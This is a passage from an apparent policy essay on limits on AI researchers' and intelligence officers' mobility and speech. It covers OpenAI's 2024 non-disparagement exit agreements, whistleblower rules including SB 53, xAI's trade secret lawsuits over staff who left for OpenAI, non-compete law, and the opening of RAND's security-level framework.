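There are few public figures on permits, refusals or prosecutions under either law. In *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets legislation* (West, 2024), the chief security officer discussed the scheme's first four months. Elsewhere, he told former staff that he expected "no issues" in most cases, but this was a prediction rather than a count. If officials approve nearly every request, most applicants lose only time, and the government still gets a record of who is working where. A high refusal rate would mean the scheme was closing off a large part of some people's careers.

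The US government should have better numbers, because the director of national intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees every year how many former staff hold covered foreign jobs, and with which employers and governments. Agencies must also notify Congress of each waiver every quarter. The annual report must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, so the government could publish most of it. The totals would still omit people who took a forbidden job without reporting it.

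### A temporary bar compared with a lifelong promise

Intelligence officers who wait out the 30-month employment bar are still bound by their secrecy agreements. The bar is easier to enforce than those agreements, and it keeps officers from working for or with people who would want to learn what they know.

A time limit on an employment bar makes sense for knowledge that goes out of date. The phone software that DarkMatter bought worked only on particular versions of the operating system, so the manufacturer's updates could make it useless. An officer's knowledge of current tools and targets will also often lose value over time. Informants' names stay sensitive, so the promise of silence has to last longer than the employment bar. The ability to build new hacking tools also lasts, and a government that wants to keep it from an adversary needs something like the permanent rule for the six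 countries.

AI researchers know specific training methods and also have the judgment to invent new ones. A short ban on joining a rival could protect a method that will soon be out of date, but the researcher's judgment lasts for years. Stopping any rival from benefiting from that judgment would mean preventing the researcher from working at all.

A bar on certain jobs costs workers more than a promise of silence because it can mean turning down better-paid work. The US statute does not require the government to compensate them for the lost pay. The difference can be substantial, as DarkMatter offered its recruits higher pay than CyberPoint did. The restriction is still fairly narrow, since workers can still take jobs with American employers and most private companies abroad.

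These limits may also hurt the country, because some work for foreign governments serves American interests. ODNI acknowledged this when it released its directive in 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*. Training an ally's analysts is one likely example. A permit system lets officials allow such work, unlike an absolute ban, but it also requires them to judge each employer correctly. The State Department licensed CyberPoint's work for the UAE, and DarkMatter later hired the team assembled for that work.

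### Why domestic employers are exempt

Governments restrict foreign security work to keep military and intelligence skills away from other states. The Australian Department of Defence explains its law by saying that other countries want the skills people learned in Defence to gain a strategic advantage. An officer who joins an American defence contractor does not create the same risk, because the contractor has to follow the same classification rules and may well sell to the officer's old agency. The CIA also has no domestic competitor that could take its business.

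Export rules would not necessarily stop a private company's staff from joining a domestic competitor. CyberPoint lost its contract and its managers to a competitor, DarkMatter, but prosecutors charged the men with working without a licence, not with harming CyberPoint. If DarkMatter had been an American company with the right licence, the managers could have joined it without breaking the export rules. CyberPoint would then have had to rely on its own contracts and on trade secret law, as xAI has in its lawsuits over researchers who left for OpenAI.

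A version of 3073a for AI researchers could stop someone from leaving a US lab to build military systems for the Chinese government, but it would not stop them from joining another American lab. It might even allow a move to a state-owned company abroad for ordinary commercial research, because the current statute covers only security-related work. To close that gap, Congress would have to treat AI research in general as security work, and many more researchers would then need permission to change jobs.

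## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

A frontier AI lab controls a large part of its researchers' pay, although it cannot revoke a security clearance or send anyone to prison. Researchers receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that they can sell later. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to own it. Until May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used vested equity to make departing staff promise never to criticise it. It withdrew this demand within a week of the terms becoming public, but former staff still had to keep its secrets.

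### What departing staff signed

Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May, that the exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. The non-disparagement clause barred "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to anyone outside the company in a way likely to harm its reputation. It went well beyond defamation law, which deals with false statements, because a true statement can also be disparaging. Signers also promised to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever" and accepted liability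 for all the damages a breach might cause OpenAI.

According to the post, OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed one, a rough upper estimate because several people on the original list replied that they had never signed. The post also interpreted another clause as forbidding anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this clause only stopped people from interfering with the company's business relationships, and the post conceded that he might be right.

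Because the agreement was itself secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former researcher had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. Some of the people on the list had gone on to test AI models or advise governments, jobs in which their opinion of OpenAI mattered. The post therefore asked former staff who were free to speak to say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more informative.

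### The threat to vested equity

Vox published the documents behind the policy on 22 May. A separation letter said departing staff had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

One man refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional sales that a private company organises so that staff can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so he could have owned equity worth millions of dollars on paper with no practical way to sell it.

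A court might have refused to enforce the promise because signers got nothing new in exchange, as with Victor Marchetti's exit oath to the CIA. They only kept equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that its incorporation documents had always made that equity conditional on signing. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said that according to more recent legal advice it was unlikely to be enforceable. But most people would not risk millions of dollars to find out, and Vox reported that most of those who objected eventually signed.

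OpenAI's threat was harsher than the remedy in *Snepp*, which took only the earnings from one book. OpenAI threatened to take pay for years of earlier work, even if the employee made no money by speaking, and its documents gave it discretion to act without going to court first.

People also kept quiet for reasons other than money. Barnes said that financial penalties had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The agreement probably had some effect on her anyway, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises.

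### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, although he did not yet know what he would say. TIME valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated it was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and he believed he had given it up.

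The refusal preserved his right to express an opinion about the company, which he had been willing to give up $2 million to keep. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could not reveal the company's secrets.

On 18 May, the day after Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published incorporation documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. Altman formally approved those clauses by signing the documents, though he may not have read them.

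On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, according to CNBC. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees.

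### Which promises survived

Some release letters said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the exit agreement at all. Others released people only from their promises not to disparage the company or solicit its staff or business contacts. One man who had worked there in 2017 realised that he was free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still could not mention that he had promised not to. He asked the human resources department for permission to talk about the promise, and it agreed.

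None of these letters cancelled the confidentiality agreements that people had signed when they were hired. A researcher could now publicly call OpenAI reckless, but still could not describe an unreleased training method to a new employer. The Fourth Circuit made the same distinction for Marchetti, who could criticize the CIA but could not disclose classified information he had learned there.

For a private lab, however, the line leaves much less room for criticism, because a confidentiality agreement can cover almost anything that staff see at work. Barnes thought these agreements did more than the non-disparagement clause to suppress safety criticism of AI companies. The confidentiality agreement already forbids a researcher from complaining about something she saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause only matters when her criticism relies on public information. Barnes also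 mentioned informal pressures, such as the fear that a lab would stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends there.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. TIME's count and the letter's list of names show that six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, because governments did not yet oversee those companies effectively. They also called existing whistleblower laws inadequate, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

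The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns in public, so long as trade secrets remained protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

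OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The fourth is the most contentious because it could excuse breaching the confidentiality that the third preserves. The letter accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once a company had an adequate one. But it left open who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If employees decide, a company cannot be sure which secrets it can protect.

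The accusations that accompanied the letter were modest. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a newspaper interview was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that agreements still in force may have prevented the signatories from saying more. The signatories may also have had little more to say, and confidentiality makes it hard for the public to tell which is true.

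Former staff have spoken more openly since. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them asked a federal judge in April 2025 to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, they accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission, which would probably have counted as disparagement under the old exit agreement.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from talking to the SEC about a possible breach of securities law.

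The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They said that staff also needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. The consent requirement resembled prepublication review, but it was seriously flawed because the company would have learned of a complaint before the regulator did and could have stopped it.

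Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

OpenAI had already started changing its documents, but the whistleblowers' lawyers argued that this was not enough. In 2015 the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR over a restrictive agreement, even though KBR had agreed to correct it and notify the staff who had signed it. The SEC has continued to enforce the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker for separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

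The rule helps only a researcher whose concern involves securities law, for example because the company has misled investors about its safety testing. It does not protect someone whose only concern is that a model is dangerous. The lawyers also invoked the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. This federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

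### California's law and the stalled federal bill

California partly closed this gap in 2025 with SB 53, which sets safety and transparency rules for frontier AI developers. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a violation of the law's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not retaliate against the employee for such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

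Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a sufficient likelihood that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A product that harms many people in minor ways would not qualify.

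The law protects some employees more than others. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee with a California contract can report a violation of the act. If the company has broken no rule, only "covered employees" can report a catastrophic risk, meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who found that a new model could help make a weapon would therefore be protected, but an engineer who noticed the same thing while making the model cheaper to run might not be. Labs also often use outside testers, but legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

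Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public, to whom federal civil servants can sometimes disclose unclassified information.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Tech Policy Press explains that they must update the whistleblower every month and report at least quarterly to officers and directors, except those accused in the complaint. But in a small research team, the details of a complaint may identify its author. Employers must tell all staff about their rights and get them to acknowledge a written notice each year, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). The text passed by the California Legislature lets employees who sue successfully recover their legal fees.

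There is no comparable national law. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect staff who report AI security weaknesses or violations of federal law. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (January 2026), a guide from the legal publisher CEB, described federal proposals as stalled. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

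### Equity without a gag clause

In December 2025 OpenAI also ended a restriction on vesting for new employees as companies competed for talent, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier vesting lets employees resign with less financial loss, but it also gives more people shares that would lose value if their criticism hurt the company.

Jacob Coxon avoided that conflict when he resigned from Anthropic, a rival lab, in September 2026. He had been there four months, and none of his equity would have vested for another two. He posted that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's valuation rose, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning contained no technical secret, so an ordinary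 confidentiality agreement would have done little to prevent it.

### Protecting secrets while allowing warnings

Labs have good reasons to keep confidentiality terms. Without them, a company would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets. If a method could make dangerous systems easier to build, keeping it secret also slows its spread to less careful developers. One commenter on the LessWrong post supported contracts that stop the spread of insights into AI capabilities, but opposed contracts that prevent criticism. Confidentiality also helps outside evaluators such as Barnes, who wanted labs to trust her with confidential information. Labs would be unlikely to do so if she might publish it.

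The case for exempting safety disclosures is that employees may be the only people outside management who know about a danger, and the company has a financial reason to conceal it. Most warnings do not require technical details. A researcher can report that a model helped a tester plan an attack, or that managers cut a safety test short, without explaining how the lab trained the model.

The hard cases are those where the training method is itself dangerous. The best solution is a confidential report to a regulator, because it lets the regulator learn the secret without revealing it to competitors. Intelligence staff can already take classified information to an inspector general for the same reason. An exemption for such reports does very little harm to a lab's business, so I see no good commercial argument against it.

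 Its value depends on whether the regulator has the expertise and the legal power to act.

Public disclosure is riskier for the company because competitors can read it too. Barnes supported an idea that would reveal less. A lab would mark certain public commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a given capability level, and employees could anonymously attach public objections to them. Readers would learn that insiders doubted a commitment without learning any technical details.

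### The researcher's bargain and the official's

The table compares a CIA officer's secrecy agreement with the exit agreement that OpenAI used until May 2024.

| | CIA officer | Departing OpenAI employee |
|---|---|---|
| When the person signs | On joining, before seeing any secrets | On leaving |
| What the person receives | A job and access to classified information | Equity the person has already earned |
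| What the person promises | To protect classified information and submit writing for review | Not to disparage the company or reveal the agreement |
| What a breach can cost | Earnings from the publication and, for some disclosures, prison | All vested equity, plus damages |
| Who can check the enforcer | Courts, an inspector general and Congress | Courts and, for reports of securities violations, the SEC |

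The officer has a better deal in one important respect, because he can read the terms and turn down the job. OpenAI presented its terms after employees had done the work and could no longer negotiate their pay.

The officer also has more institutions to turn to than an OpenAI employee does, although the courts did not help the plaintiffs in *Edgar*. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board was supposed to supervise management. It fired Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned and much of the board resigned.

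Publicity changed OpenAI's terms faster than formal oversight has changed the intelligence agencies' rules. The company dropped its non-disparagement clause six days after Piper's article, while the agencies' common review policy took seven years. OpenAI has to compete for researchers, who can go to another lab if they dislike its terms. But a lab could bring back a ban on public criticism just as quickly, and SB 53 would only stop it from blocking reports to the authorities or within the company.

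## xAI's lawsuits over researchers who left for OpenAI

After OpenAI dropped its exit terms, its former staff were still bound by confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, which other labs rely on too. Two lawsuits that began in 2025 tested how much these protect a lab when its researchers join a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and sued OpenAI itself the next month. The judge quickly issued an order restraining Li, who had allegedly copied files, but she dismissed the case against OpenAI twice, the second time for good.

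### The files Li allegedly copied

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, and deleted his browser history and system logs. On 25 July he also received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later and was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

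On his last day, Li certified in writing that he had returned all of xAI's documents. The company discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that detects such transfers. It says Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in two meetings and a handwritten statement that he had taken files and tried to conceal it. He then agreed to let xAI's experts search his devices and accounts. But according to the complaint, he had changed the password to the most important account on the day xAI confronted him, and his lawyer later said Li could not remember the new one. xAI sued on 28 August.

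The complaint gives only xAI's side and describes the secrets vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" better than those in ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that xAI accused Li of taking its "entire code base".

### What others took in their heads

The lawsuit against OpenAI concerned eight people, including Li, who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. The accusations varied a great deal. The table draws on OpenAI's court filings and a law firm's summary of xAI's amended complaint.

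| Person | Alleged to have left as files | Other grounds for complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Grok's source code, which he uploaded to personal accounts | A presentation he allegedly gave to OpenAI during recruitment |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Source code and other material, which he copied to a personal device | He joined an OpenAI team working on similar technology |
| A senior finance executive | Possibly a plan for expanding data centres; OpenAI said xAI had not plausibly alleged that he took anything | He took a similar role at OpenAI |
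| Other former employees | Nothing, according to OpenAI | They had seen confidential information at xAI |

Li allegedly gave the presentation on 13 July, twelve days before the copying. Anything confidential in it must therefore have come from his memory or from earlier material. OpenAI denied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the presentation had happened.

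xAI later said that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, released that July, because it was behind in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and other methods used after the main training run. Li understood these methods whether or not he had any files.

### What the owner of a trade secret must prove

xAI sued both Li and OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016. The owner has to show that the information meets the definition of a trade secret, which under the act also requires that competitors cannot readily work it out by proper means. As evidence that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, xAI cited its staff training, background checks, encrypted devices and confidentiality agreements.

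The owner must also prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant disclosed or used the secret without consent, or acquired it by improper means such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. This is usually the hardest part when a researcher changes jobs, because the owner needs evidence of what happened after the person left.

Li promised to protect xAI's confidential information "during and after" his employment, with no fixed end date, much as a CIA officer promises silence for life. In practice, the promise may protect a training method for only a few months, until the method becomes generally known. The owner of a trade secret also has to sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

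xAI's agreement defines confidential information very broadly. It includes "know-how", techniques and any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Taken literally, that could cover most of what made Li worth hiring. The law does not let an employer claim so much. General skill and knowledge are free to take because they are not secret, since other people in the field have them too, and because workers could not earn a living without them. The British judgment that Justice Stevens quoted in *Snepp* makes the same distinction.

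California courts have applied this reasoning to confidentiality agreements. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeals court refused to enforce terms so broad that they would have permanently barred a man from working in his part of the financial industry. A lab whose agreement covers everything may therefore get less protection than one whose agreement names particular kinds of secret.

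The distinction is harder to apply to research than to a customer list. Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is a skill. The exact settings that xAI found for Grok 4 could be a trade secret. It is less clear how to classify a researcher's knowledge that xAI tried a promising idea and it failed. That knowledge can save a rival months, and the researcher can hardly avoid using it, because nobody would repeat an experiment they expect to fail.

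### The order against Li

On 2 September 2025, five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order. She signed xAI's draft with some changes, so the word "Proposed" remains in the title of US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025).

The order gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for up to two weeks, so that experts could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list every place where he had stored it. The order barred him from destroying evidence and from using or disclosing any of xAI's information, including anything he remembered.

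Two further clauses restricted Li's work and communications until xAI confirmed that it had deleted all the confidential information in his possession. He could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or communicate about generative AI with any employee, supplier or customer of those companies. Because ChatGPT has so many customers, the second clause, read literally, would have stopped him from discussing his field with much of the public.

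The order was to expire on 7 October, five weeks later, unless the judge or the two sides extended it. Li had to explain at a hearing that day why a longer injunction should not replace it. He was also under federal criminal investigation, and the judge let him object to any part of the order that might force him to incriminate himself. But if he refused access to an account, xAI could not confirm the deletion and he could not start work.

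The order is weak evidence of what a lab could win in a contested case. According to Bloomberg Law, Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue an order. xAI also had an unusually strong case, with computer logs and an alleged confession. The bar on working for a competitor would end once the files were gone, although Li would still remember what he had learned at xAI.

Li lost the job anyway. *XAI V. OpenAI*, an analysis by a trade secrets lawyer (Tishler, 2026), says that OpenAI revoked his offer after the order. OpenAI says it revoked the offer shortly after he accepted it, which he had done by 1 August, so the accusation alone may have been enough to lose him the job.

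### Why the claims against OpenAI failed

In October 2025, before either side had to hand over evidence, OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge accepts the facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "mere access is not misuse" and argued that xAI had described actions by its former employees but none by OpenAI.

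xAI tried several ways of connecting OpenAI to the alleged thefts. It said that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link to a cloud storage site the day before he uploaded the code. OpenAI replied that the site held paperwork about pay and benefits, and that by xAI's own account Li had uploaded the code to a personal account. The original complaint never claimed that he passed the code to OpenAI.

xAI also argued that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts. Li and Fraiture had dealt with the same recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded material while negotiating their offers. Judge Lin found this insufficient. Companies often recruit several people from one competitor, and many people use Signal, so neither fact strongly suggests that a recruiter asked for stolen code.

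An employer can also be liable for what its staff do as part of their jobs, but that did not help xAI either. Li never started at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's reading of the complaint, Fraiture had deleted his copies while he was still on garden leave from xAI (a period in which a departing employee is paid but does not work). *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a Beck Reed Riden post on the case, reports that xAI's amended complaint alleged that Li opened his accounts from OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with his never having worked there.

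Tishler points out that the restraining order may have hurt xAI's case, because keeping Li out of OpenAI removed any chance of showing that he had used the files there. But a company that has just lost its source code can't reasonably be expected to let a competitor use it so that it can win a bigger lawsuit.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked to pause the case for six months while it investigated, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

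The new complaint focused on Li's alleged presentation, so the question became whether a lab may ask a candidate about work done for a competitor. Lin dismissed the complaint on 15 June. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI was treating a question about someone's experience as encouragement to reveal secrets. Such questions are routine, and a different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in The Star's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

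This rule is sensible for hiring in general, but it lets a lab learn a good deal from candidates if it asks open questions and never requests anything confidential. A candidate who wants the job has a reason to impress the interviewer and may reveal more than the interviewer asked for. The candidate could still be liable, but the old lab would first have to find out what the candidate said.

Lin did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again, calling a further attempt "futile" (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit as US judge calls amending claims 'futile'*). xAI would now have to win an appeal to revive the claims. These rulings did not affect the separate case against Li. The September 2025 order was only temporary, so it did not settle whether he had misappropriated anything.

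### Proving that a rival used a method

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that its secrets had reached OpenAI's models or research. Courts often infer this kind of transfer from a product. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code for a new firm, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving that an expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

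An AI lab would struggle to find comparable evidence. Its competitors release better models every few months anyway, and several labs may be working on the same idea. xAI could not tell from a sudden improvement in ChatGPT's reasoning whether the method came from Li, a published paper or OpenAI's own experiments.

Beck Reed Riden also argues that nobody fully understands how these models work, and quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic saying so. This seems less important, because a court would not need to interpret the finished model. The lab's training code, experiment records and internal messages should show which methods it used and when it adopted them. But xAI needed some evidence of use before it could demand those records.

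Even full access to the new lab's records might not be enough to prove that a researcher used a secret he or she only remembered. A stolen file can leave matching code or a record of the transfer. If a new colleague suggests a training method in a meeting, the records may show only that the team tried it the following week. The old lab would then have to prove that the suggestion came from its secret work rather than from general expertise.

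### When a court may stop someone taking a job

The Defend Trade Secrets Act largely rules out the simplest way around these problems, which would be to keep the researcher from joining the rival at all. Under the act, an injunction may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". A judge may put conditions on a job, but they must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with state laws that protect people's freedom to work.

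The order against Li came close to these limits because it kept him out of the work OpenAI had hired him for, but it was temporary and based on evidence of copied files. Nobody seems to have tested whether it crossed them, given his lawyer's concession. A similar order against one of the employees who had only seen confidential information would have been much harder to justify.

California goes further and has, since 1872, voided any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions, such as for a person who sells a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's highest court refused to exempt non-competes that are limited in scope. Under a law in force since 2024, such terms are unenforceable in California no matter where or when the parties signed them. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in the state.

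Employers without a valid non-compete have sometimes argued "inevitable disclosure", which means that the new job is so similar to the old one that the person cannot do it without using the old employer's secrets. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995. William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its plans for sports drinks, had accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade. PepsiCo did not claim that he had stolen anything, but the court upheld an order that kept him from starting the job for about five months, partly because he had not been fully candid about leaving.

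California's courts reject this argument, though some other states accept versions of it. As Tishler explains, a state appeals court reasoned in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) that accepting it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete after the fact. The employee would be bound by a restriction he had never agreed to or been paid for.

The argument fits AI researchers unusually well. A researcher who spent a year improving Grok's reasoning and then joins the team doing the same for ChatGPT can hardly avoid drawing on what worked before. In a state that follows *PepsiCo*, xAI might have asked a court to delay such a move by a few months without proving any theft. But the same reasoning would apply to almost every experienced researcher who changes labs, so courts that accepted it readily would in effect impose a non-compete on the whole field.

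Most other US states enforce non-competes to some degree. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a judge in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in 2025.

### DeepMind's paid non-competes

In Britain, a lab can delay a researcher's move by contract, because courts there enforce non-competes that pass a reasonableness test much like the one Stevens described in *Snepp*. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that London-based Google DeepMind had used non-competes to stop some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. Six months was common for researchers who did not manage others, and some senior staff had to wait the full year. DeepMind kept paying them. Google said it used such terms selectively.

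DeepMind's paid waiting period delays a researcher's move without requiring proof of misuse, which trade secret law could not do for xAI. Paying researchers while they wait is fairer to them than the US bar on foreign security work by former intelligence officers, which comes without compensation. The cost also gives DeepMind a reason to restrict only people with valuable secrets.

Even so, researchers who wait out a year-long non-compete fall behind in their work, and the pay may not make up for that. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that people at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. A ban that long is excessive for insights that soon go out of date, and it doesn't stop a researcher from talking to friends at other labs in the meantime.

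### What non-competes do to mobility and innovation

The best evidence on non-competes comes from places that changed their laws. Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently without the legislature realising it. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors in Michigan with those in other states that still did not enforce such contracts. The rate of job changes among Michigan inventors fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers have.

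Hawaii, by contrast, banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that the workers' mobility rose by 11 per cent and pay for new hires by 4 per cent.

Restricting moves between companies could increase or reduce innovation. People who change jobs spread useful ideas, but a company may invest less in research if its staff can take the results to a competitor. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. They found that patenting fell by 16 to 19 per cent over the ten years after a state made non-competes easier to enforce by an average amount. Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, found that stricter enforcement led established firms to invest more but reduced the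 number of new firms.

None of these studies concerned frontier AI labs, which keep many of their methods secret rather than patenting them. But the argument that companies won't invest without non-competes looks weak in this industry. xAI says it spent billions of dollars developing its technology, and it did so from Palo Alto, where it could not enforce a non-compete against the people doing the work.

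The studies treat the slower spread of ideas as a drawback. Slower spread may be a benefit when the methods are dangerous, but a non-compete also delays methods that make AI safer.

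## RAND's security levels for AI research secrets

xAI's defeat in its case against OpenAI suggests that a lab cannot count on a court to repair the loss of a research secret, so much depends on how well it guards the secret beforehand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published a framework for this on 20 July 2026. They set out what a lab would have to do to protect its algorithmic insights from attackers of different strengths, and they included several controls that intelligence agencies use. Almost all of these controls stop working when a researcher leaves.

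### Five levels of protection

The framework extends an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights. It has five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a few days and about $1,000, and the next is a single professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third class covers criminal groups of about ten experienced people with $1 million, as well as insiders, who have less money but already have access to sensitive material. The fourth is a routine operation by a leading state agency, which might involve 100 people, a year and $10 million. The fifth is a state's top-priority operation, which might involve 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

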